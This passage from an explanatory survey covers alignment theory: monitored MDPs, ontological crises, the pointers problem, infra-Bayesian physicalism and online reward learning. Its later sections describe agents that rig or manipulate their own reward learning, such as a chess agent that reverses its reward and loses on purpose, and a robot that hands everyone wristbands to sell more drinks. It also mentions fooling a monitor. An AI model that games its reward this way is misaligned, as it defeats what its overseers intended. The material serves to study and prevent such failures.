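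The Bayesian and pessimistic agents differ more when the worst case is unlikely. Suppose the only way to a goal worth 1 crosses a patch of floor that no sensor covers. The floor is probably harmless, but the agent assigns a 1% probability to a reward of −10 for crossing it. The Bayesian agent calculates an expected total of $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and crosses. The pessimistic agent considers only the worst case, a total of −9, and stays where it is forever. If the designer had set the lowest possible reward at −0.5, it would have crossed too. Each rule depends on a number that no experience can correct, either the prior probability or the lower limit on rewards. Assuming the worst makes sense if a hidden mistake could be disastrous and the agent has an acceptable alternative. Otherwise, it can make the agent give up a great deal to avoid something very unlikely.

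### Beyond small grids

A table stores the reward for each state separately, so an agent that learns the reward in one state learns nothing about the reward in another. People generalise, so someone who knows that plants in the kitchen need water will assume the same about plants in the bedroom. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replace the table with a neural network that predicts the reward from the environment's state and the agent's action.

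In one experiment, a robot waters eight plants in a room of 100 cells. It gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. The environment has more than $10^{21}$ states, far too many for a table, so the robot learns with a neural network. When the robot could check its reward for a deduction of 0.2, the network learned to water nearly optimally and soon stopped checking. Versions that counted unseen rewards as 0 or skipped them kept checking, as in the small grids.

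In another experiment, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because the rewards on the right could be anything. The robot watered the plants on both sides almost equally well, and its average squared error in predicting rewards was 1.004 times as large on the unmonitored side as on the monitored side. It succeeded because watering had the same reward on both sides, which the robot could not check.

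They then added cacti to the unmonitored half, with a reward of −1 for watering one. The robot had never seen a penalty for this and watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The ratio of errors rose to over two billion, mostly because the robot's predictions on the monitored side were almost perfect.

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions are mostly similar where the robot has seen many rewards, but can differ widely for an unfamiliar plant. The training procedure repeatedly draws $N$ models and improves the policy according to its average reward under the $k$ models where it does worst. Suppose six of ten models predict 1 for watering a new plant and four predict −1, while leaving it alone gives 0. The average of all ten is 0.2, so a robot with $k = 10$ would water it. The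 average of the worst five is −0.6, so a robot with $k = 5$ would not. $k$ therefore sets how cautious the robot is, between averaging all the models and assuming the worst. The range of possible rewards comes from the models instead of a fixed limit.

In the final experiment, the robot could see the rewards for plants and cacti on the left, and the right side also contained five new kinds of plant. With a single reward model, it watered one of the new kinds about 4.0 times per episode, nearly as often as the familiar plants on that side. With $k = 5$ or $k = 1$ out of ten, it watered that kind about a fifth as often and the familiar plants more. Some of the change may have come from using many models instead of one, and the main comparison doesn't include $k = 10$, which would separate that effect from the effect of $k$. Whether the robot should water the new plants less depends on whether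 they need water, and it will never see a reward that shows whether they do.

These algorithms all assume a truthful monitor. If the agent could make the monitor show a reward of 1 for an empty corridor, the reward model would record it as a true reward, and the agent would have a delusion box. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy and adversarial rewards to future work.

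## Carrying a utility function into a new model of the world

The robots in the previous section could see which state they were in and only had to learn what each state was worth. The list of states never changed. An agent that improves its model of the world may have to replace that list and the variables it uses to describe the world. A model's states and variables make up its ontology. A utility function that the designer wrote for the old ontology assigns no value to the states of the new one.

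De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the term "ontological crisis" for cases where an agent adopts a new model of the world in which its utility function is no longer defined. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the designer can write the goal in terms of atoms. But atoms aren't clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and a quantum model may not include them at all. After switching to such a model, the agent predicts the world better but can no longer compute its utility.

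A utility function defined over observations avoids the crisis because the set of possible observations stays the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the environment, and the agent may manipulate any signal used to represent it. Instead, he tries to translate the utility function from one model to another. Hibbard assumed that an algorithm could match a specification to a learned model, and de Blanc's method is an attempt at such an algorithm for small models.

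### Two corridors

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The utility of a new state is the expected utility of the old state:

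$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' labels. If the models are nearly identical, the map should also be nearly one-to-one.

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones, and asks how well each model can simulate the other. Start with a new state, translate it into the old model, apply an action there, and translate the result back. This should give what the new model predicts for that action. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $x$ in the old and new models, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the tables of observation probabilities. De Blanc's criterion is to minimise

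$$\sum_x \Bigl[ D\bigl(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi\bigr) + D\bigl(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi\bigr)\Bigr] + D\bigl(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\bigr) + D\bigl(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi\bigr).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all starting states. It is 0 if the translated prediction is perfect. Moves in the corridor are deterministic, so the divergence for each starting state is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the translation assigns to the correct result.

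De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. It found several local optima. The best $\phi$ in ten runs was:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utility was 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, so the bottom row is the new utility. The agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as we would hope.

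The models match less well than this result suggests. If the agent moves right from the middle of the new corridor, it always reaches cell 4, but the translated prediction gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36. It gives 0.14 to staying in the middle and 0.50 to reaching the right end, because the old corridor is one cell shorter. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This holds for the two ends, but the new middle cell maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

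### Where the translation is arbitrary

The goal in this example is easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the right end. Suppose the goal had instead been to stand in old cell 3, which is third from the left and second from the right. In the new corridor, the third cell from the left is the middle cell, and the second from the right is cell 4. In the table, the middle cell has utility 0.496 and cell 4 has utility 1, so the agent stands in cell 4. A designer who had counted from the left would have wanted the middle cell, but the old model does not record which end the designer counted from.

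Symmetry causes a more serious problem. Suppose both models contain a sealed valve that points left or right and never moves, and nothing the agent observes depends on it. Mapping left to left and right to right gives a perfect score, and so does swapping them. Mapping each position half to left and half to right scores worse, because a valve that never moves is more predictable than that mapping implies. The program will end up with whichever perfect map is closer to its random starting point. If the utility is 1 when the valve points left, the utility function has an even chance of being reversed in the new model.

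This follows from the requirement that labels not matter. The method does better with the reversed variable $r$ in Hibbard's example, because a later sensor reading distinguishes its two values, so only one map fits perfectly.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for finite models with the same sensors and actions, and the computation is intractable for large ones. He suggests that in practice a programmer could specify a family of models and translate the utility function into each one before switching the agent on.

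### Extending a reward to every model

Kosoy's instrumental rewards apply to every model that predicts observations, but a designer may know how to write a reward only for the states of one model. The designer must then extend that reward to all instrumental states. Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's map should do this correctly, because the reward it produces might violate the requirement that a mixture's reward be the average of its components' rewards.

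She suggests two other ways. One is to choose the extension that varies least. The designer's reward fixes an affine function's values at certain points, and therefore on the line, plane or larger flat space through those points. Of the affine functions with those values, the one that varies least is the one whose linear part has the smallest norm, which is a measure of size.

The box with two levers, whose state $(p_1, p_2)$ gives each lever's chance of lighting the lamp, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the designer's model contains only two kinds of box, $(1,0)$ with a reward of 1 and $(0,1)$ with a reward of 0. An affine extension has the form $a + b\,p_1 + c\,p_2$, and to agree with the designer it must satisfy $b - c = 1$ and $a = -c$. With the distance Kosoy uses between instrumental states, the norm of the linear part is $|b| + |c|$. The smallest possible value is 1, but every $b$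 between 0 and 1 achieves it. Here are three of these extensions:

| Extension | Box $(1,0)$ | Box $(0,1)$ | Box $(1,1)$ | Box $(0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1 + p_1 - p_2)/2$ | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| $1 - p_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that found a box in which both levers work could assign that box any reward from 0 to 1. Ordinary Euclidean length would select the middle row. But Kosoy notes that the natural norms for instrumental states are not of this kind, so the smallest extension is usually not unique, and she thinks the approach may not yield much.

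She also suggests choosing the simplest extension. Every instrumental reward corresponds to an experiment and a way of scoring it, so a program that computes both can describe the reward. The agent would use the shortest program that agrees with the designer's reward, or average over all programs that agree with it, giving shorter ones more weight. This assumes that a computable experiment exists, which her theorem does not guarantee, and she leaves the question to future research.

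In the lever example, "pull the first lever and score 1 if the lamp lights" gives the reward $p_1$, and "pull the second lever and score 1 if it does not" gives $1 - p_2$. The two programs would be about equally long, so the instruction set would determine which is shorter, just as it determined which chute Mennen's agent would use. Averaging them with equal weights gives the middle row, which is a compromise. The agent can learn from repeated trials whether both levers work, but not whether the designer would have liked that.

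### The pointers problem

De Blanc and Kosoy start from a model that a designer has written down. When an AI tries to help a person, the relevant model is in the person's head, and parts of it may be wrong. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. This person doesn't merely want to believe that ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, what should the AI do?

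Wentworth represents a person as an ideal Bayesian agent with a causal model of the world. Most variables in the model are latent, meaning the person infers them rather than observing them directly. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are all latent, since the eyes receive only light. The person's utility is a function of the true values of these variables, which the person may never know. Wentworth later gave the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would care whether your name was really on it, but you might never find out.

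To make a decision, the person only needs to know how the available actions would change the utility, so they don't have to compute all of it. They can therefore value the happiness of strangers they have never thought about, and their model can describe a world far too large to work through in detail.

The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, in the real world or in another agent's model corresponds to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "corresponds" means. Wentworth thinks the concept of a tree probably corresponds to something, while the concept of a ghost probably doesn't. Trees form a repeating pattern, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that studying one tree helps to predict others.

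Without a way to carry the utility function into a new model, the AI must use either the person's model, whose predictions may be wrong, or a better model, which may not contain the variables in the utility function.

Two obvious ways around the problem fail. Suppose the AI shows the person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Most pictures of a world with a genocide won't show the genocide, and those that do will mostly come from the news, so the AI may conclude that the person wants to keep mass graves out of the news. The AI could instead ask the person to rank its actions, but the person can't predict all their consequences, and the person's model may have no way to represent some actions. Premodern thinkers, for example, might have had no way to think about genetic engineering.

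In reply to a comment, Wentworth derives a version of the averaging identity and concludes that a person's behaviour alone cannot show whether their utility function is over latent variables or over observations and actions.

### Replies to the pointers problem

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied that the AI should use the person's prior as well as their utility function. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person does not trust this belief, the AI will make plans that the person has reason to reject, even if it has their utility function exactly right. Using the person's prior need not make the AI less accurate, because any evidence that would persuade the person to trust the AI's model would also persuade an AI with that prior. Demski means the prior that people would endorse on reflection, with its obvious errors removed. Wentworth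 thinks there is probably a general way to match variables between models, which would report an error for things like ghosts, though he agreed that how to handle such failures depends on what people want.

One reader objected that ghosts pose no problem. Someone can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, and this wish makes sense even if there are none. Demski answered with the harder case of a person who justifies nearly all their values by the happiness of their ancestors' spirits. After learning that there are no spirits, this person might give up those values, keep them without the justification, reinterpret what it means to make an ancestor happy, or revise only the values that the belief had distorted. People could reasonably differ in their responses, and a map that depends only on the structure of the two models cannot determine which one a particular person would choose.

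Another reader argued that an advanced AI will understand English, so people can pick out the right variables by describing them in words, and the remaining problem is to make the AI care about them. Wentworth replied that the AI may well have the right variables, but people still need a way to make its training refer to them. Suppose an AI is trained to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI could understand exactly what the person means and still produce a design whose side effects appear only after the button is pressed. The reader had already granted that an AI can understand a request without carrying it out properly, but considered that a separate problem. They disagree mostly about what to include in the pointers problem. Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021),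 tries to separate several related problems that readers had confused.

In her review of Wentworth's post, Kosoy calls the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had asked nearly the same question about a single agent that changes its model. She adds that a person is a learning agent, so what looks like a fixed, mistaken model is better treated as a prior over many models. The utility function then has to make sense in all of them.

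She outlines how this could work. The person starts with a vague model that leaves some transition probabilities open. Each hypothesis in the prior is a more detailed model, with a map from its states to the vague model's states that respects the transitions. Each detailed state has the reward of the vague state it maps to.

For example, a vague model of de Blanc's corridor might have only three states: the left end, the middle and the right end. In this model, a move from the middle leads either to the end in that direction or back to the middle, with no fixed probabilities. The four-cell and five-cell corridors both fit this description, with all their inner cells mapped to "middle". A utility of 1 at the right end carries over exactly, without a search for a map. But the vague model has no third cell, so it can't express the goal of standing there. The designer has to choose a model that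 is detailed enough to state the goal but vague enough to stay correct after later discoveries.

Following Demski, Kosoy wants the AI to use the person's prior too. With the same prior and utility function, it is not obvious how the AI could do better than the person. She suggests that it could have different sensors and actions, including access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses. Her outline leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when two hypotheses always predict the same observations.

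### Putting utility on events

In all these proposals, utility is a function of complete states of some model. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that a rational agent needs no such function. He criticises a view he calls "reductive utility", in which a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, utility is a function of possible worlds, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy. On this view, a utility function that depends on beauty or consciousness has to contain a way to detect them in an arrangement of particles.

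The requirement that utility be computable excludes some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A sequence of digits can represent each possible world, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that looks for the 1 will run forever on a sequence of all zeros, because no finite part of the sequence shows that the agent never presses the button. This utility function is discontinuous, like that of Mennen's agent that keeps waiting.

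Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. They assign probabilities and values directly to events, such as "there is a paperclip in the box". There need not be any complete worlds, because one can always add further detail to an event. The values have to fit together. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both happen, then

$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

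*Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) discusses a book by Richard Bradley that uses Jeffrey's theory to reorganise the whole field of decision theory.

An agent that works with events can handle the button without examining an infinite sequence. Suppose it assigns a probability of ½ to never pressing the button, ¼ to first pressing it on day 1, ⅛ on day 2, and so on. Before day 1, the expected utility is 0. After $n$ days without a press, the probability that the agent will ever press the button is $1/(1+2^n)$, so the expected utility is −3.3 after one day and −9.4 after five. Pressing the button at once has a utility of 10, so the agent presses it.

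Assigning values to events also seems to help with a change of ontology. Tables and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from what it observes. When it learns about quarks, it adds new events and can keep the values of the old ones, but the old values don't determine the new ones. Suppose "a paperclip in the box" has a value of 0.8, and the agent then learns that paperclips can be steel, with probability 0.75, or plastic, with probability 0.25. The probability-weighted average of the new values must be 0.8. Values of 1 for steel and 0.2 for plastic satisfy this, and so do values of 0.8 for both.

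Kosoy's review of Demski's post makes a similar criticism. She agrees that the ontology problem is real but thinks the theory gives at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change the values of those events, and would include a proof about how well the agent does. She also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and points out that working with events does not always avoid uncomputability. Suppose someone picks a random program, and the button gets pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. A computer can calculate the probability of a press on any given day, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute.

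Demski prefers to go further and replace Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms with the requirement used in logical induction, which might deal with such cases. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It requires only that nobody can easily exploit the agent's expectations with a series of bets. Demski concedes that when delay has a real benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it would eventually press it. He considers this an unsolved problem because the people who built the agent might strongly object.

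In a discussion of the post, Demski said he wants to avoid ruling out preferences people may actually have. People combine different ways of describing what matters, and he sees no reason to assume that they ever arrive at a function of some fixed set of things. Kosoy replied that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, so an AI should learn how they change rather than expect a theory of rationality to predict it. Her case is stronger on results, because Demski's post contains no theorem about how well his agent would do. But the AI would still have to decide which changes to follow, and the example of the person who believed in ancestral spirits shows how hard that can be.

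### Putting utility on computations

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives another answer to the ontology problem. It describes an agent that treats itself as part of the physical world and assigns utility to the computations that the world carries out. The agent's hypotheses about physics can each have their own set of physical states, but the programs are the same in every hypothesis, so the utility function needs no translation.

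They considered requiring every hypothesis to include a map from its physical states to the things the agent values, much like the maps in Kosoy's later outline for a person. They objected that once a hypothesis contains such a map, it takes only a few more bits to add an absurd exception, such as a law that doubles the fine-structure constant, which governs the strength of electromagnetism, if all paperclips are red. An agent that favours short hypotheses would have to take such a hypothesis seriously.

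An agent that wants diamonds would instead value certain computations that simulate the physics in which someone has defined diamonds. Kosoy and Appel work out a similar example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

To use such a utility function, the agent has to know which programs the universe is running. Kosoy and Appel define this with a construction called the bridge transform. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen shows 0. The program counts as running if the hypothesis rules out the program having the other output while the screen still shows 0.

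| Hypothesis | Can the output be 1 while the screen shows 0? | Is the program running? |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the program's output, which could be 0 or 1 | no | yes |
| The screen shows 0 whatever the program outputs | yes | perhaps |
| The output is certainly 0, and so is the screen | no | yes |

The last row shows that if the agent is already certain of a program's output, the program counts as running even if nothing in the world depends on it. Kosoy remarks that the answer to "is the universe running 2+2?" is roughly always yes. To avoid this, a hypothesis must leave some outputs open without assigning them definite probabilities. The theory therefore uses infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which are sets of probability distributions, and judges each policy by its worst case.

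The middle row leads to an odd restriction. The agent can prove from the physical facts that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Suppose running program $J$, which simulates a joyful life, adds 1 to utility, and running program $P$, which simulates a painful one, subtracts 1. If the agent starts a computer that runs $J$, the worst case is that $P$ is running too, which gives 0. If it switches off a computer that runs $P$, the worst case is that $P$ is still running somewhere and $J$ is not, which gives −1. Doing nothing also gives −1 in the worst case. The agent therefore improves its worst case by starting $J$ but never by stopping $P$.

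The monotonicity principle means, in effect, that the agent can never prefer that fewer computations run. Most people think that some lives are worse than no life at all, and would want to stop a simulation of such a life. Kosoy has called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. A year after publishing the theory, she wrote that every solution she knew required accepting some strange philosophical claim. In her review of Wentworth's post, she said it was unclear whether the theory could reasonably describe humans.

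She later proposed a different condition governing which programs run. Under this condition, two logically equivalent programs either both run or both don't, and monotonicity no longer follows. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions without the monotonicity requirement, which it calls the biggest limitation of the earlier version. If the new definitions hold up, an agent of this kind could want to stop $P$.

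Under the new definitions, what exists still depends on which computations run anywhere in the universe, in any form. For an agent that values diamonds, a diamond in a faithful simulation would be as good as one in the ground, but a picture of a diamond would not. In the 2021 version, running exactly the same program a second time adds no utility, because utility depends on which computations run, not on how many times they run. Someone who wants diamonds they can wear, or as many paperclips as possible, would have to reject this or find a different set of programs to value. The theory is also unfinished. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies it to the kind of physics that caused the crisis in de Blanc's first example, describes the framework as still somewhat tentative.

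## Agents that learn their reward function while acting on it

De Blanc's agent had a utility function and needed to carry it into a new model of the world. An agent may instead start without one and learn it from people, for example by asking questions. If it acts on the answers while still collecting them, its actions affect both which reward function it learns and how much reward it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can go wrong.

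### Choosing whom to ask

In one example, a child must choose between two careers and asks one parent for advice. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child treats that answer as final. The banker's reward function $R_B$ is easy to satisfy and gives 10, while the doctor's, $R_D$, gives 1. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's.

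In general, the agent interacts with its environment for a fixed number of steps, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. A reward-learning process $\rho$ gives a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ for each reward function after each complete history $h$. The child's process gives $R_B$ a probability of 1 after "banker" and $R_D$ a probability of 1 after "doctor", whichever parent answers. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

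$$R^\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h),$$

which is its reward according to whatever it has concluded by the end.

Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It asks its mother, because this gives a reward of 10 instead of 1. The child learns nothing from her answer and has in effect chosen its own reward function.

Now suppose that asking the mother also lowers the reward by 1, whichever career is right.

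| | Reward under $R_B$ | Reward under $R_D$ | Reward the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking its father is better under both reward functions, but the child still asks its mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. The child can make this mistake even when it is unsure what its parents will answer. If the mother says "banker" with probability $p$ and the father with probability $q$, asking her is worth $9p$ and asking him is worth $1 + 9q$. The child therefore asks its mother whenever $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than one ninth.

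### A reward fixed by the environment

The trouble comes from letting the child's choice determine which reward function counts as correct. A process is uninfluenceable if the environment determines the correct reward function and the history serves only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a link $\eta$ that gives a probability for each reward function in each environment $\mu$, such that

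$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

This is exactly a hidden-state utility, with the environment as the hidden state. To see why, let $U(h, \mu) = \sum_R P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, R(h)$ be the expected reward for history $h$ in environment $\mu$. Substituting the link into the formula for $R^\rho$ gives

$$R^\rho(h) = \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h)\, U(h, \mu),$$

which is the averaged utility. Conversely, any hidden-state utility $U(h, \mu)$ defines an uninfluenceable process, in which the correct reward function in environment $\mu$ is the one that gives each history $h$ the value $U(h,\mu)$. By the averaging identity, an agent with such a process is an ordinary Bayesian agent, like the one with the sealed valve.

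Unriggability is a weaker condition. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$ be the average reward function after history $h$, with each $R$ weighted by its probability. A process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history, the expected value of $e_\rho$ at the end is the same under every policy. The agent can still learn, but it can't expect to push its conclusion in a direction it chooses. For the child, the probability of concluding $R_B$ must be the same whichever parent it asks.

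| What the child believes | Probability of $R_B$ after asking the mother | After asking the father | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, each with probability ½ | ½ | ½ | uninfluenceable |
| All four equally likely | ½ | ½ | unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | riggable |

In the second row, no link between environments and rewards can produce the child's conclusions. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and the child is certain that $R_B$ is correct, so $R_B$ must be correct in BD. If the father says "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely and the child is certain that $R_D$ is correct, so $R_D$ must be correct in BD, which contradicts the first case.

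In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compared these conditions to ideas from the study of treatments. The agent's choice has no effect on the reward function in any individual case if the process is uninfluenceable, and no effect on average if it is unriggable. Asking the father instead of the mother changes the child's conclusion from $R_B$ to $R_D$ in BD and from $R_D$ to $R_B$ in DB. These effects cancel out if BD and DB are equally likely.

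### From one condition to the other

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The probability a Bayesian agent expects to assign to an environment in the future equals the probability it assigns now, whatever policy it follows. Since the link turns probabilities of environments into probabilities of reward functions, the expected conclusion doesn't depend on the policy either.

The converse holds if the set of environments is large enough, as the set of all deterministic environments always is. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same predictions and the same average reward function $e_\rho$ after every history, so the two processes have the same optimal policies.

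In an unriggable process, the expected conclusion is well defined after every partial history. Each new observation changes it by some amount $\tau$, and these changes average to zero whichever action the agent takes. A deterministic environment is a table of what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions. The proof takes the correct reward function in such an environment to be the initial expectation plus the changes for every entry in its table:

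$$\eta'(\mu) = e_\rho(h_0) + \sum_{a} \tau\bigl(a, \mu(a)\bigr).$$

Here $h_0$ is the empty history, $a$ runs over all sequences of actions, and $\mu(a)$ is what the agent would observe after $a$. The new prior keeps the original predictions and makes the entries for different sequences independent, given the earlier ones. Once the agent has a history $h$, the changes along its own path add up to $e_\rho(h) - e_\rho(h_0)$. The changes for the sequences it did not follow still average to zero, so its expected reward function is $e_\rho(h)$, as in the original process.

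For the child with four equally likely environments, the correct reward function in BB becomes $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$, which is worth $15 - 0.5 = 14.5$. The correct reward function is worth 5.5 in BD and DB, and −3.5 in DD. If the mother says "banker", the child averages 14.5 and 5.5 and gets 10, as before. If she says "doctor", the child averages 5.5 and −3.5 and gets 1. The child's behaviour is the same, but the reward function in BB now penalises success as a doctor, which nobody proposed.

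The link isn't unique, since the values 20, 0, 0 and 2 for BB, BD, DB and DD also give 10 after "banker" and 1 after "doctor". A child who learned that its parents disagreed would expect 5.5 under the first link and 0 under the second.

Sometimes the original four environments are not enough. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child chooses one parent, and then both answers become visible. The child now knows which environment it is in, but in BD it still concludes $R_B$ if it chose its mother and $R_D$ if it chose its father. The proof therefore adds twelve impossible environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments has probability 1/16, and together they predict the same observations as the original four.

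So the theorem does not show that an unriggable process learns about anything real, because the hidden parameter may exist only in environments the designer knows to be impossible.

### Manipulation without rigging

An unriggable process rules out the mistake in the child's table. If one policy is certain to beat another under every candidate reward function, then each candidate has a threshold between the two policies' rewards. Both policies lead to the same average reward function, so they share the same average threshold, and the better policy scores above it while the worse one scores below. With four equally likely environments and the deduction of 1, asking the mother is worth 4.5 and asking the father is worth 5.5, so the child asks its father.

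Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any riggable process can be made to sacrifice reward with certainty by changing its candidate reward functions in a way that preserves their mixtures. Subtracting 1 for asking the mother was one such change.

But an agent can manipulate an unriggable process in other ways. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally its reward is 1 if its own side wins and 0 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse the reward, so that it gets 1 if its own side does not win. The probability that it will want white to win is ½ either way, so the process is unriggable. Against an equal opponent, the agent might expect about ½ by playing to win under the normal reward, but it can expect nearly 1 by reversing the reward and losing on purpose.

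An early post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, describes an agent that randomises its preferences because genuine learning is slow or incomplete. Suppose the agent can serve only one of two people and gets a reward of 1 for serving the right one. If each is equally likely to be the right one, its expected reward is ½ without further information. But if its learning process lets a coin toss settle the question, the agent can toss a coin, serve whoever is selected, and count a reward of 1. Although the toss favours neither person, it gives the agent no information about whom it should serve.

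In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong argues that such processes are also unstable, because they depend on a coincidence of probabilities that new information usually destroys. If the child finds its mother's diary and raises its estimate of the probability that she will say "banker" to 0.8, asking her is worth 8.2 while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the child now has a reason to prefer its mother's advice.

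Armstrong illustrates the equivalent uninfluenceable process with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. The child gets each answer with the same probability as before, but both parents' answers have a common cause. Finding the ghost's diary equally changes what the child expects from each parent, so the process stays unriggable.

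The chess agent could have a ghost too. A hidden fact might determine whether white ought to win, and the coin might always land so that the agent's reward, after any reversal, matches that fact. Every history would be as probable as it is without the hidden fact, but losing on purpose would be the right thing to do. Whether we call this manipulation depends on what we think determined the reward, and we can't tell that from the agent's behaviour alone.

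### What would have happened otherwise

Armstrong and colleagues give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain using a reward function in an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward function someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't influence that function. If it must maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own reward function and put it inside. If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, it can still put its own message inside, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

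The general method uses a default policy $\pi$. In each environment, the correct reward function is whatever the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed $\pi$:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

The agent does not have to follow $\pi$, and can use any evidence about what would have happened if it had. For example, if the default policy $\pi$ is to ask the mother and the child already knows what she would answer, the child does not need to ask.

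*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) applies the same idea to a robot that hands out wristbands meant for people aged 18 and over at a concert, and later gets reward for selling drinks to anyone who has a wristband. The robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. To prevent this, the designers can make the reward for each drink depend on whether the buyer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot then gives wristbands and sells drinks only to people it believes are old enough, without checking every ID.

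The drawback is that the designers may want the actual wristband to control the robot. If a guard corrects a wristband, the correction now matters only as evidence about the person's age. The same problem would arise if someone tried to correct the agent's goals in a way the default policy did not allow for.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic method that makes a process unriggable without necessarily making it uninfluenceable. After each action, the method adds a correction to the reward function so that the expected conclusion stays the same as under the default policy. Suppose the child knows it is in BD and the default is to ask the mother. If it asks its father instead and hears "doctor", the correction is $R_B - R_D$, so the child still ends up with $R_B$.

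The correction can also produce strange reward functions. Suppose one action always selects $R$, and another selects $R$ or $R'$ with equal probability. If the first action is the default, the correction changes the second action's two possible reward functions to $\tfrac32 R - \tfrac12 R'$ and $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$. The agent never gives $R'$ more weight than $R$, but half the time the second action gives it a reason to score badly on $R'$.

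### The experiment with the two parents

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual method in a small grid. A robot starts with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Its father is one step to the west and its mother two steps to the east. $R_B$ gives 10 for reaching the money, $R_D$ gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 each turn. Until the robot asks a parent, its learning process gives each reward function a probability of ½.

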